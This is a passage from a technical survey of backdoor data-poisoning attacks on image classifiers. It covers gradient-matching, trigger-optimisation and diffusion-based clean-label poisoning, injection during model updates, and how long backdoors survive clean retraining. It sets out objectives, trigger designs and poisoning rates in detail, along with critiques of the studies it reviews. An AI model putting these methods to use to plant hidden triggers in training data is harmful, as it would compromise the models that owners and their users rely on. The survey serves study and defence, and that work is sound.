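The attacker wants the victim's training program to change the weights as if it were learning that source images with the patch belong to the target class, but cannot put such mislabelled images in the dataset. Sleeper Agent therefore makes small changes to correctly labelled target-class images so that they push the weights in the same direction. If $g_a$ is the gradient the attacker wants and $g_p$ is the gradient the poisoned images produce, the attacker minimises

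$$1 - \frac{g_a \cdot g_p}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way. If $g_a = (3, 4)$ and $g_p = (4, 3)$, it is $1 - 24/25 = 0.04$, so a training step on the poisoned images moves the weights in nearly the direction the attacker wants.

The attacker computes these gradients on a surrogate model. The gradients change as a model learns, so Souri and colleagues retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data several times while they optimise the images. They also select which images to poison instead of choosing them at random. They demonstrated the attack on ImageNet and against models whose details the attacker did not know. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the attack needed far more than 20 poisoned images to work on CIFAR-10.

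### Narcissus: a trigger that resembles the target class

Turner and colleagues made the target class harder to recognise. Narcissus, the 2022 attack by Zeng and colleagues, instead makes the trigger resemble the target class. The attacker trains a surrogate, using public images and examples of the target class, and then searches for one faint pattern $\delta$ that makes the surrogate even more confident about target-class images:

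$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{x \in \text{target class}} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t).$$

The resulting pattern acts as a concentrated version of features the class already has. The victim's network tends to learn it along with the natural features, so the trigger no longer has to compete with them. At test time, the same pattern makes other images look like the target class to the network.

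The attacker needs only representative images of one class, not the rest of the training data or the victim's model. This is close to the minimal-knowledge setting of the 2018 study, but with correct labels. Zeng and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training data or less and report success rates 30 to 64 times those of earlier clean-label attacks that used the entire training set. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so where the ratio was 30, the earlier attacks succeeded at most about 3% of the time. The ratio is therefore large mainly because the older methods barely worked with so few poisoned images.

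Narcissus also shows that the conditions in Yu and colleagues' theorem are not necessary, because those conditions require a trigger that lowers a normal network's confidence in the target class, and the Narcissus trigger raises it. Zeng and colleagues leave open the question of why their attack works so well with so little data.

### Poisoned images from an image generator

Developers with few training images increasingly use image generators to produce more, a practice called generative data augmentation. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), Xiang, Zhao and colleagues planted a backdoor in this step. The generated images inherit the labels of the originals, so the labels are correct. People also expect generated images to contain small flaws.

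Their attack, InvLBA, works inside Stable Diffusion, a model that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent representation, adds random noise to it, and then removes the noise in steps to produce a new variant. Partway through, the attacker changes the latent representation $z$ to

$$z' = (1+w)\,z + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the same for all poisoned images. The attacker chooses them beforehand by training them until a surrogate classifies the resulting pictures as the target class. A limit on the difference between $z'$ and $z$ keeps the change small, and the remaining noise-removal steps make it less visible. The trigger thus alters how the generator draws the picture and has no fixed appearance in the pixels.

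Xiang and colleagues generated four variants of each original image and poisoned 20% of all the images in the target class. In the three smaller datasets (marked S below), each class had 100 originals and 400 variants, so they poisoned about 100 images. The third column gives the best result among six rival attacks, with or without generated images.

| Dataset | InvLBA's attack success rate | Best rival | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
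|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S | 98.27% | 12.51% | 0.27 |
| ImageNet-10-S | 72.44% | 40.89% | 0.20 |
| CelebA-S (faces) | 97.56% | 75.20% | 0.44 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 53.15% | 19.53% | 0.67 |
| Cars | 39.91% | 21.36% | 0.43 |
| Pets | 69.12% | 32.44% | 1.46 |

InvLBA's average success rate was 71.74%, 46.43 percentage points above Narcissus, the best competing attack overall. The surrogate in these tests had the same design as the victim's model. With other victim models, the success rate on the three smaller datasets ranged from 50% to 98% and was lowest on Cars, which has 196 classes.

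The competing attacks did badly even on the original photographs. Label-consistent poisoning averaged 2.43%, Sleeper Agent 4.21% and Narcissus 25.31%. The small datasets may be part of the reason, since 20% of a 100-image class is only 20 images. Adding generated images weakened most of the attacks further. COMBAT, which trains a trigger generator with the help of a surrogate model, fell from 22.70% to 7.86%.

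Xiang and colleagues explain this drop with the quantity $\gamma$ from Yu and colleagues' bound. They argue that a normal network stays more confident about generated target-class images that carry a trigger, so the trigger is harder to learn. Their measurements support this only weakly. On Pets, the confidence rose from 0.29 to 0.30, too little to explain COMBAT's fall from 18.08% to 4.40%. On ImageNet-10-S, the confidence was 0.38 for InvLBA and 0.33 for existing attacks on real photographs. By this argument, the higher value should make InvLBA's trigger harder to learn, yet InvLBA succeeded far more often than any of those attacks.

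The attacker in these experiments has the victim's original images and controls the program that generates the new ones. A company that offers data augmentation as a service would have that access, as would someone who tampers with a shared augmentation tool, but an outsider who can only post pictures online would not.

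## Injection before training, with and without access to the training data

An attacker who acts before training adds all the poisoned images to the dataset at once, and the victim's program shuffles them with the clean ones. In their traffic-sign experiments, Liao and colleagues mixed 4,000 to 10,000 poisoned images into more than 200,000 clean ones. A batch of 128 therefore contained two to six poisoned images on average, about as many as the genuine images of an average target class.

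### Why networks often learn the trigger early

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean images during the first few passes through the data. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. It fell more slowly for the soft stripes of Barni and colleagues and for two attacks that work through a network's internal features. A higher poisoning rate also made the loss fall faster.

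A network needs many features to recognise cars or stop signs in all their variety, but only one to recognise a fixed trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, a 2026 paper on a defence, describes the effect in terms of gradients. If a batch contains $N$ poisoned images, their gradients add up to approximately

$$\sum_{x \in B_{\text{poison}}} \nabla_z L(x) \approx N\, g_{\text{trigger}},$$

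where $z$ stands for the network's class scores and $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is the part of the gradient that the trigger causes in every image. As a simplified example, suppose each of six poisoned images pushes the weights one unit in a direction that depends on the trigger and one unit in a direction that depends on the picture. The six trigger parts add up to 6. The picture parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$.

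Networks often learn the backdoor early in training, but not always. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, found cases with the BadNets patch where the loss on poisoned images was no lower than on clean ones. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), the loss on poisoned images dropped rapidly only when the attack had a single target class. With ten target classes, the loss was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones.

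The gap in loss between poisoned and clean images can also close as training continues. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) confirmed that poisoned images are generally easier to learn, but found that some clean images end up with an equally low loss. Li, Koren and colleagues examined the 1% of training images with the lowest loss after 20 training passes with the BadNets patch. Only 26% of these images were poisoned on CIFAR-10, compared with 89% on traffic signs.

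Liao and colleagues did not report separate losses, but their attack used one mask and one target class, which favours early learning. They trained for at most 20 passes and kept the version of the network that was most accurate on data held back from training (the validation set). If the network learned the mask in the first few passes, almost any version the victim might have kept would contain the backdoor.

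### The 2018 traffic-sign experiment

The German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images of 43 kinds of sign. Liao and colleagues used 32-by-32-pixel versions of the images and expanded the training set to 235,254 images by rotating, scaling and shifting the originals. They divided the expanded set into a major set of 211,734 images and a minor set of 23,520.

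In the known-data setting, the victim trained on both the major and minor sets, and the attacker made poisoned copies of images from them. In the minimal-knowledge setting, the victim had only the major set and the attacker had only the minor set. In both settings, the victim reserved 20% of its data for validation.

The attacker's and victim's data may not have been fully separate. The paper calls the two sets non-overlapping but does not say whether all versions of a photograph went into the same set. If they did not, the attacker had slightly rotated copies of pictures in the victim's data. Both sets also came from the same collection, so the experiment did not test an attacker whose photographs look different from the victim's.

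The victim's network was small, with about 200,000 weights (calculated from its layer sizes). It had three convolutional layers with 6, 16 and 400 five-by-five filters, and a final layer that combined the outputs of the second and third. The attacker did not know this design and computed the adaptive mask on a surrogate with about 65,000 weights, based on LeNet-5 (1998). The surrogate's first two convolutional layers had the same number and size of filters as the victim's. Because the two designs differed only in their later layers, this was a mild test of the attack on an unknown model.

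The attacker trained the surrogate on the victim's full training set when the data was known, and on the minor set, which had a tenth as many images, when it had minimal knowledge.

Liao and colleagues tested five pairs of classes, one pair at a time. Some were random and others deliberately similar or different in shape and colour:

- a 60 km/h limit classified as a 120 km/h limit
- "yield" classified as "dangerous curve to the right"
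- "stop" classified as a speed limit
- "no entry" classified as "ahead only"
- "keep right" classified as "keep left"

The maximum intensity change was 10 throughout. The table gives the average attack success rate over the five pairs, with the accuracy loss in percentage points in brackets.

| Mask and attacker's knowledge | 4,000 poisoned images | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, known data | 94.84% (0.20) | 96.58% (0.28) | 97.15% (0.22) | 97.64% (0.26) |
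| Adaptive, minimal knowledge | 88.13% (0.41) | 90.61% (0.28) | 89.13% (0.48) | 91.6% (0.41) |
| Static, known data | 72.14% (0.64) | 62.86% (0.62) | 93.21% (1.0) | 88.22% (0.82) |
| Static, minimal knowledge | 22.02% (0.84) | 48.02% (0.48) | 54.48% (0.83) | 50.85% (0.36) |

Without access to the training data, the attack success rate at 10,000 images was about six percentage points lower with the adaptive mask and 37 points lower with the static mask. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most one point, and that drop occurred in the setting where the static mask had its highest success rate.

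The paper's text gives 88.22% as the static mask's best result with known data, but the result at 8,000 images is higher, at 93.21%. The static results fall by nine points between 4,000 and 6,000 images and then rise by 30. Each figure averages only five pairs, so one pair changing from complete success to complete failure would lower it by 20 points. The paper gives no results for individual pairs or repeated runs, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

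With minimal knowledge, the adaptive mask's success rate was 88.13% at the smallest number of poisoned images tested, 4,000 (1.9% of the training data), and first passed 90% at 6,000 (2.8%). The abstract's claim of success above 90% at a poisoning rate of about 1% therefore does not apply to this setting either.

### Why the static mask failed without the victim's data

Liao and colleagues attribute the static mask's collapse to a lack of variety in the poisoned pictures. To learn the mask itself, a network has to be trained on many different pictures that contain it. Otherwise, the network can memorise the poisoned pictures.

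The dataset sizes support this explanation, though the paper does not make this inference. The minor set had 23,520 images in 43 classes, an average of about 550 per class, and all the poisoned images in an experiment came from one class. For a class of average size, the attacker would have to use each image about seven times to produce 4,000 poisoned images, and about 18 times to produce 10,000. With known data, an average class had about 5,500 images, so the attacker could produce 4,000 poisoned images without repeats and 10,000 by using each image about twice.

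Extra copies give the same pictures more weight during training but do not show the network the mask on new ones. This fits the results with minimal knowledge, where the static mask's success rate rose from 22% with 4,000 images to 48% with 6,000 and then stayed close to 50%.

A second cause may be that, with known data, the victim's dataset also contains the clean original of each poisoned image, with its correct label. The two pictures differ only in the mask, so the network cannot fit both labels by memorising the scene. With minimal knowledge, the clean original is missing, so the network can fit the false label by using some detail of the picture, such as a branch behind the sign, that will be absent from the triggered test images. The 2018 experiment cannot separate this effect from that of repetition.

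Li, Sun and colleagues tested limited access more systematically in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023). They restricted the attacker to fewer poisoned images, images from fewer classes, or images from a different source than the victim's. Attack success fell significantly under all three restrictions, and it fell most for a trigger that blends a fixed pattern into the image.

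Their explanation is that a network uses every feature that helps it fit a label, so it learns to associate the target class with a combination of trigger and picture content. When the content changes at test time, part of that combination is missing. The class restriction would have mattered less in 2018, because Liao and colleagues took the poisoned images and triggered test images from the same source class. The other two restrictions are more relevant, because their attacker had few distinct pictures and a real attacker might also have pictures from a different source.

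### An earlier attack with no knowledge of the data or model

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) had already shown in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that a fixed pattern can succeed without the victim's data. They tried to make a face-recognition network identify anyone carrying the trigger as one chosen person. They divided a dataset of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people into separate sets for training, making poisoned images and testing, so that the attacker had none of the victim's images.

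The trigger was a pattern $k$ blended into the photograph $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

For example, if a pixel has a value of 100 and the pattern has 200 at that position, blending at $\alpha = 0.2$ gives $0.2 \times 200 + 0.8 \times 100 = 120$. No pixel value can change by more than $255\alpha$, so the maximum change is 5 at $\alpha = 0.02$ and 51 at $\alpha = 0.2$.

Chen and colleagues used either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise as the pattern. They often blended it faintly into the poisoned images and more strongly into the test images. A triggered image counted as a success only if the network gave the target person a probability above 85%. The table shows some results for a network trained from scratch, whose clean accuracy without poisoning was 97.83%.

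| Pattern, with $\alpha$ in the poisoned images | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Success at test $\alpha = 0.1$ | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | 115 | 97.26% | 37.26% | 83.00% | – |
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | 577 | 97.13% | 92.96% | 99.89% | – |
| Random noise, 0.2 | 115 | 97.82% | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Random noise, 0.2 | 577 | 97.73% | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |
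| Random noise, 0.2 | 1,154 | 97.72% | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

The smallest attack altered about 0.02% of the dataset but a much larger share of the target class. The average person had about 470 frames, so 115 poisoned images would make up a fifth of that person's pictures.

Liao and colleagues criticised these triggers as too visible, which is fair for the strong versions used at test time, since blending at 0.5 can change a pixel value by up to 128. But blending the cartoon at $\alpha = 0.02$ changed pixel values in the training images by at most 5, half the limit in the 2018 experiment. Chen and colleagues found the random noise hard to notice at 0.2, whereas the cartoon at that strength looked like a watermark.

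The 2018 static mask succeeded only half the time with 10,000 images, so 115 is remarkably few. The stronger triggers at test time explain part of the difference. Variety probably also helped, because Chen and colleagues put the pattern on randomly chosen faces instead of on hundreds of pictures of one kind of sign. Their results suggest that an attacker with a fixed pattern does not need the victim's own images if the substitutes are varied enough.

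Chen and colleagues also tested a case in which the victim trained only the last layer of a network, using earlier layers that other researchers had trained on clean faces. The cartoon became harder to implant, needing 1,154 poisoned images for a 92.70% success rate, compared with 230 for 95.70% in training from scratch with the same blending. Random noise became easier to implant, with 11 poisoned images giving a 99.86% success rate at a test strength of 0.5. Clean pretrained layers therefore do not reliably protect the victim, since they may already respond to the attacker's pattern.

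The attack needed the fewest poisoned images when the trigger was a single photograph. Five slightly noisy copies of one person's picture, labelled as someone else, were enough for a 100% success rate in all ten trials. This backdoor works only for that photograph and close variants of it, so the network has much less to learn.

### Ten images on handwritten digits

How easily a network learns a faint pattern also depends on the images it is added to. Liao and colleagues tried the static mask on MNIST, which has 55,000 handwritten digits for training, using an intensity change of 1, the smallest possible. Training with ten poisoned zeros labelled "2" gave the attack a success rate of nearly 100% and did not reduce clean accuracy.

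They attribute this to the digits' simple shapes and clean background, which also helped Barni and colleagues' brightness ramp. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their checkerboard's perfect score on faces, which have smoother backgrounds than other photographs. The MNIST result covers only one pair of digits, and it is weak evidence of how many images an attacker would need for natural photographs.

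### Choosing which images to poison

Most attackers in these studies choose the images to poison at random. If a network learns more from some poisoned images than from others, choosing them carefully could make the attack work with fewer poisoned images.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) identifies useful images by counting forgetting events. A network forgets a poisoned image when it gives the target label after one stage of training and a different label after a later one. Poisoned images that the network learns once and never forgets probably have ordinary content that is easy to associate with the false label. Images that it forgets repeatedly are harder to learn and may make it rely more on the trigger.

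*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that about 62% of poisoned images were never forgotten. Removing the least-forgotten images had a negligible effect on the attack if they made up less than 60% of the poisoned set, while removing the most-forgotten ones weakened it greatly. Much of a randomly chosen poisoned set is therefore redundant.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* chooses which images to poison by starting with a small pool, training a network, dropping the images with few forgetting events, refilling the pool with new candidates and repeating. The pool is small because a network trained with every candidate poisoned learns the backdoor quickly and hardly forgets any of the images, so the differences between them disappear.

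*Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) criticises this search as computationally demanding and too dependent on the images that happen to be in the pool. Its method instead chooses images during training, alternating between selecting the poisoned images with the highest loss and adjusting the network to reduce the loss on them. The method therefore concentrates on images that remain hard to learn.

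These methods require the attacker to train at least one network on data like the victim's, so an attacker with only a fixed pattern and a few photographs cannot use them. They also rank images by how one network learns them, and the ranking may be less useful if the victim's network has a different design.

### Why a surrogate's mask works on another network

In 2018, the adaptive mask had as few pictures to work with as the static mask, yet it still succeeded 91.6% of the time when the attacker had minimal knowledge. Liao and colleagues argue that the model already partly recognises the adaptive mask, so it can learn from less varied examples. They cite the finding of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that universal perturbations computed on one network often fool others. Networks trained on similar pictures learn similar features, so a change that pushes one network towards predicting an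 "ahead only" sign tends to push another the same way, but more weakly.

A mask that only weakly favors the target class is enough, because the victim's training strengthens its effect. Suppose the victim's score for the target class is 6 below its score for the source class. With only these two classes, softmax gives the target class a probability of 0.25%, and the loss on a poisoned image is 6.0. If the surrogate's mask narrows the gap to 2, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.1. The victim still predicts the source class, but training has a much smaller gap to close. The adaptive mask is also the same in every picture of the source class, so the network can learn it as a new pattern even where the surrogate's features do not match its own.

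Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used this idea to classify triggers in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*. On a clean model, a positive trigger moves an image closer to the target class, a neutral trigger has no such effect, and a negative trigger moves the image away from it. Most earlier triggers, such as the BadNets patch, are neutral. Their experiments suggest that negative triggers are a poor choice. The success rate of positive triggers on unseen models was low without poisoning and much higher with it. This supports the explanation for the adaptive mask, although the attacker in their study knew both the training data and the victim's network design.

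An attacker can also use a public model instead of training a surrogate. Li, Sun and colleagues used CLIP, the model that matches pictures with phrases, because it can already recognise many kinds of object. In one method, they computed a universal perturbation on CLIP and used it as the trigger. In another, they weakened the natural content of each poisoned image $x$ by searching for faint noise $\delta$ that makes CLIP consider all $C$ classes equally likely:

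$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \left\| f_{\text{CLIP}}(x+\delta) - \left(\tfrac{1}{C}, \ldots, \tfrac{1}{C}\right) \right\|_2^2.$$

This makes the victim's network rely more on the trigger, as did the adversarial changes that Turner and colleagues used. In some of the restricted settings, the CLIP-based methods more than doubled the success rates of existing attacks.

### Transfer to larger networks and transformers

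In newer experiments, the surrogates differ more from the victim than LeNet-5 did in 2018. The universal triggers that Lin and colleagues computed on a ResNet-18 worked well on the larger ResNet-50 but less well on a vision transformer, especially at low poisoning rates.

They attribute the transformer's lower success rate to the different features the two families of network learn. That is plausible, but the transformer had also learned the ordinary task less well, with a clean accuracy of about 61%, compared with 70% for ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard, which involves no surrogate, also did worse on transformers trained from scratch. At least part of the gap may therefore come from how transformers learn from limited data. If so, a better-matched surrogate would not close it completely.

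## Injection during model updates, and how long the backdoor lasts

Many owners keep training a classifier on new photographs after deployment, because continuing from the current weights takes less computation than training from scratch. An attacker who did not poison the original dataset can try to poison the new photographs instead.

Liao and colleagues simulated such an attack with the same traffic signs, network and five pairs of classes as before. They trained the network on half of the victim's images, then updated it with the other half in batches of 128. Each update batch contained 4, 6, 8 or 10 poisoned images. They stopped after 250 batches to imitate an attacker who wants to inject as little as possible.

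Ten poisoned images in a batch of 128 can change a trained model because it already classifies most of the other 118 correctly. Each image pushes the model toward its label with a strength of one minus the probability the model already gives that label. If that probability is 98% for every clean image, the 118 clean images have a combined strength of 118 × 0.02 ≈ 2.4. Ten poisoned images that the model confidently assigns to their true class have a combined strength of nearly 10, which is about four fifths of the total, ignoring direction. In an untrained network, which is equally unsure about every image, they would supply only 8%.

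### Results at four levels of knowledge

The table gives the average attack success rate over the five pairs, with the accuracy loss in percentage points in brackets. The maximum intensity change was 10.

| Mask and attacker's knowledge | 4 poisoned images per batch | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, full knowledge | 94.01% (0.32) | 95.76% (0.27) | 96.04% (0.36) | 95.96% (0.35) |
| Adaptive, known model | 84.88% (0.62) | 93.33% (0.61) | 93.96% (0.87) | 95.19% (0.87) |
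| Adaptive, known data | 86.36% (0.50) | 87.17% (0.40) | 92.82% (0.68) | 91.52% (0.72) |
| Adaptive, minimal knowledge | 85.05% (0.66) | 90.03% (0.67) | 92.12% (0.85) | 93.12% (1.16) |
| Static, known data | 50.67% (1.30) | 64.18% (2.50) | 81.07% (2.70) | 87.73% (3.15) |
| Static, minimal knowledge | 51.47% (1.95) | 67.27% (1.97) | 70.15% (2.70) | 80.64% (3.10) |

With the adaptive mask, knowing the victim's model added 3 to 9 points for an attacker who had the training data, but at most 3.3 points for one who did not. Liao and colleagues conclude that knowing the model makes little difference, which is true for the attacker without the data. Attackers who knew the data but not the model did not do consistently better than those with minimal knowledge, even though they could train the surrogate on about five times as many images. As in the experiment before training, differences of a few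 points could be chance.

The static mask did much better during model updates than before training, where its success rate with minimal knowledge never exceeded 55%. Liao and colleagues suggest that an attack that needs only a few batches can work with less varied pictures. At ten images per batch, the attacker injected 2,500 in total, so each picture in an average-sized class from the attacker's small dataset would be used four or five times, compared with about 18 times in the largest attack before training. A short update also gives the network less chance to memorise individual pictures.

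On handwritten digits, a static mask that changed pixel values by only 1 achieved a 100% success rate with just one poisoned image per batch.

### Why updating costs more accuracy

The static mask lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.15 points when the backdoor was injected during updates, compared with at most one point when it was injected before training. Liao and colleagues attribute the larger loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses some of what it learned earlier when it trains on new data. When the backdoor is injected before training, the network learns the clean and poisoned images together, so it has no earlier learning to lose.

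The new clean images can't be the main cause, because they came from the same collection as the old ones. With full knowledge and the adaptive mask, the same kind of update lowered accuracy by only 0.35 points at ten poisoned images per batch. Most of the drop with the static mask must therefore come from the mask itself. The network already partly recognises the adaptive mask, but it has to learn the static mask's lattice from scratch within 250 batches. Learning it that quickly probably disturbs weights the network uses to recognise real signs.

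The table may also understate the losses. For injection during updates, Liao and colleagues compared the poisoned model with the model before the update, not with one updated on clean images alone. If a clean update would have improved the model, the poisoning caused a larger loss than the table shows.

### Where the 1% headline comes from

No minimal-knowledge attack injected before training matched the results claimed in the 2018 abstract, which were over 90% success and under 1% accuracy loss at a poisoning rate of about 1%. When injected during model updates, the adaptive mask met the success and accuracy thresholds with six and with eight poisoned images per batch. With six, the success rate was 90.03% and accuracy fell by 0.67 percentage points.

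Six images in each of 250 batches make 1,500, which is 1.4% of the 105,867 images in the half of the data reserved for updating. Liao and colleagues give the same percentage in their text. At four images per batch, the rate is 0.9%, closer to the headline figure, but the attack succeeded only 85.05% of the time.

However, the model trained on only 32,000 of those 105,867 images, in 250 batches of 128. Six poisoned images per batch is a rate of 4.7%, which is the better figure to compare with other studies, since they usually train on the whole dataset. An attacker would need to poison three to five times as large a share of the incoming data as the headline rate suggests.

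### A dip on CIFAR-10

Liao and colleagues also attacked a deeper network, based on the 16-layer VGG-16 design, that was already trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the training data and wanted the model to classify airplanes as birds. With ten poisoned images per batch and a maximum intensity change of 10, both masks succeeded more than 98% of the time after roughly 500 batches, and accuracy fell by 0.5%.

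The network learned the backdoor quickly, but after a few more batches its clean accuracy dropped by roughly 8%. Accuracy then recovered to about 93%, while the attack's success rate fell to 10%. With further training, the success rate rose back above 98% and accuracy held steady. Liao and colleagues suspect that small weight changes have large effects in such a deep network until it has seen enough clean and poisoned images together.

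An owner who tested the model during the first dip would have noticed a problem, and an attacker who stopped injecting during the second would have had a backdoor that rarely worked. The experimenters could watch accuracy and attack success, so they avoided both problems by continuing until the two were steady. An attacker who only uploads pictures can't see either number or decide when the update ends. The experiment also covered only one pair of classes.

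### What clean updates do in theory

In a footnote, Liao and colleagues add that the backdoor gradually disappears once the attacker stops injecting and the model continues to learn from clean data, but they give no measurements. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) studies how long this takes.

They define a backdoor's survivability as the number of updates after poisoning stops for which the attack success rate stays above a threshold, which they set at 50%. If the rate is 90%, 72%, 58% and 41% after four successive clean updates, the survivability is 3. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for models that many participants train together, uses a similar measure called lifespan, the number of training rounds in which the success rate is above 50%. *BadGCL* (2026), on models that process networks of linked items, instead measures how far the success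 rate falls across updates.

Li and colleagues first proved that clean updates remove a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere, like a bowl. The poisoned model starts at the lowest point of a mixed loss, $\alpha L_p + (1-\alpha) L_c$, where $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate, $L_p$ the loss on poisoned images and $L_c$ the loss on clean ones. With a suitably decreasing learning rate, the number of clean training steps needed to come within a distance $\epsilon$ of the best clean model is at most proportional to

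$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_c},$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_c$ measure how strongly the two losses curve.

As an example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, with a clean loss of $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and a backdoor loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. With a poisoning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, the mixed loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$, so clean updates start from there. The gradient of the clean loss is $\theta$, so at a constant learning rate of 0.1 each clean step multiplies the weight by 0.9, and the weight falls below 0.1 after 22 steps. Doubling the poisoning rate moves the starting weight to 2 and raises the number of steps to 29. If the starting weight stays at 1, raising the learning rate to 0.5 reduces the number of steps from 22 to 4.

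The proof does not extend to neural networks. A bowl-shaped loss has one lowest point, so clean training leads back to it from any starting weights, but a network can fit the clean images equally well with many different weights, some of which preserve the backdoor. If a filter responds only to the trigger, its output on clean images is zero, and those images produce no gradient to change it. This may explain why earlier studies, as Li and colleagues note, found that training on further clean data did not reliably remove a backdoor when the data stayed the same.

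### Fifteen updates with drifting data

In practice, owners update a model because the data has changed. Li and colleagues imitated this with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They trained a small network, ResNet-9, on half of the training images, then updated it 15 times with images from the other half. With each update, they rotated the digits four degrees further or shifted the colours of the CIFAR-10 images slightly further. Without updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on CIFAR-10.

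The attacker poisoned the data once, for either the first model or the first update, usually at a rate of 10%. The triggers were the BadNets patch, a blended pattern and the WaNet warp. In every case, the attack's success rate gradually declined over the following clean updates, while clean accuracy stayed level. Two larger networks showed the same trends.

Backdoors planted in the first model usually lasted longer than those planted during an update. Li and colleagues think that full training embeds the backdoor more broadly in the network. The amount of training also differed, since the first CIFAR-10 model trained for 80 passes through its data and each update lasted five. The attacks in the table above relied on 250 batches of an update, so they probably produced the less durable kind of backdoor.

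Survivability also rose when the experimenters strengthened the trigger by enlarging the patch, blending the pattern more heavily or increasing the warp. The warp, the least visible of the three triggers, had the lowest survivability. The experimenters did not test the 2018 masks, but these results suggest that a backdoor triggered by a faint mask would fade sooner than one triggered by a visible patch.

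As the poisoning rate increased, survivability first rose, then fell, eventually reaching zero for all three attacks, contrary to the convex theory. Li and colleagues do not explain why. Poisoning two or five updates in a row usually made the backdoor last longer after the attack ended, though not for every attack and dataset.

Larger changes in the data made the backdoor fade faster. This fits the idea that training on clean images does little to remove the backdoor directly, and that it fades mainly because the network has to change other weights to fit the new data. When the learning rate rose to a high peak and then fell again during each update, most backdoors failed after a single update, with almost no loss of accuracy.

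The 15 updates were artificial, with a small, regular change each time. Real data may change suddenly or hardly at all, so the experiment shows which conditions shorten a backdoor's life, but not how many months one would last in a deployed system.

A backdoor that has stopped working may still be present in the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that after a defender has apparently removed a backdoor, a few passes of training on data with a small number of poisoned images can reactivate it. If backdoors that fade through ordinary updates behave the same way, an attacker could restore one with far fewer poisoned images than were needed to plant it.

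### Slow poisoning and shared training

Experiments with federated learning also suggest that the strongest backdoor is not always the most durable. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines the results after each round. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), poisoning every round produced a strong backdoor, but its success rate settled below 25% within 53 rounds after the attack ended. With sparse, gradual poisoning, the success rate took 250 rounds to fall that far.

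*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) models a backdoor's success rate as falling by a fixed proportion with each clean training step. If a backdoor starts at 95% and loses a tenth of its current success rate at each step, it is still just above 50% after six steps and falls below 50% after seven. *STAIN-FL* found a more complex pattern, in which the speed of the decline depended on how the attacker had planted the backdoor.

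Some attacks on federated learning barely weaken after the attackers stop. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious participants attacked during a 100-round window, and the success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards. The attack gives triggered images internal features like those of the target class, so honest training is less likely to undo the change. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after 400 rounds. Their optimised trigger continued to work, while the BadNets patch gradually lost its effect. Participants in federated learning control their own local training, so an attacker who only supplies images might not achieve the same durability.

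### Models trained not to forget

Continual learning is a group of methods for teaching a model a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. One approach adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the earlier tasks, $I_i$ measures how important that weight was to those tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Replay, another approach, mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into the new data.

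Both can preserve a backdoor along with legitimate skills. In the one-weight example, clean training moves the weight from 1 back to 0. If the owner adds a penalty of $1.5(\theta-1)^2$ for moving away from the old value, the total loss is lowest at 0.75, so three quarters of the backdoor's shift remains however long clean training continues. Lin, Ye and colleagues describe this risk in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) and add that a replay memory containing poisoned images would reinforce the backdoor at every later task.

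Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, tested whether an attacker could attack an early task by poisoning the training data for a later one. Their trigger for handwritten digits was a five-pixel-wide frame that raised the pixel values of the black border by about 8 on a 0-to-255 scale. For CIFAR-10, they used a watermark with a similar frame, which changed pixel values by less than 3. The models learned five tasks in order, and the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data for the last one.

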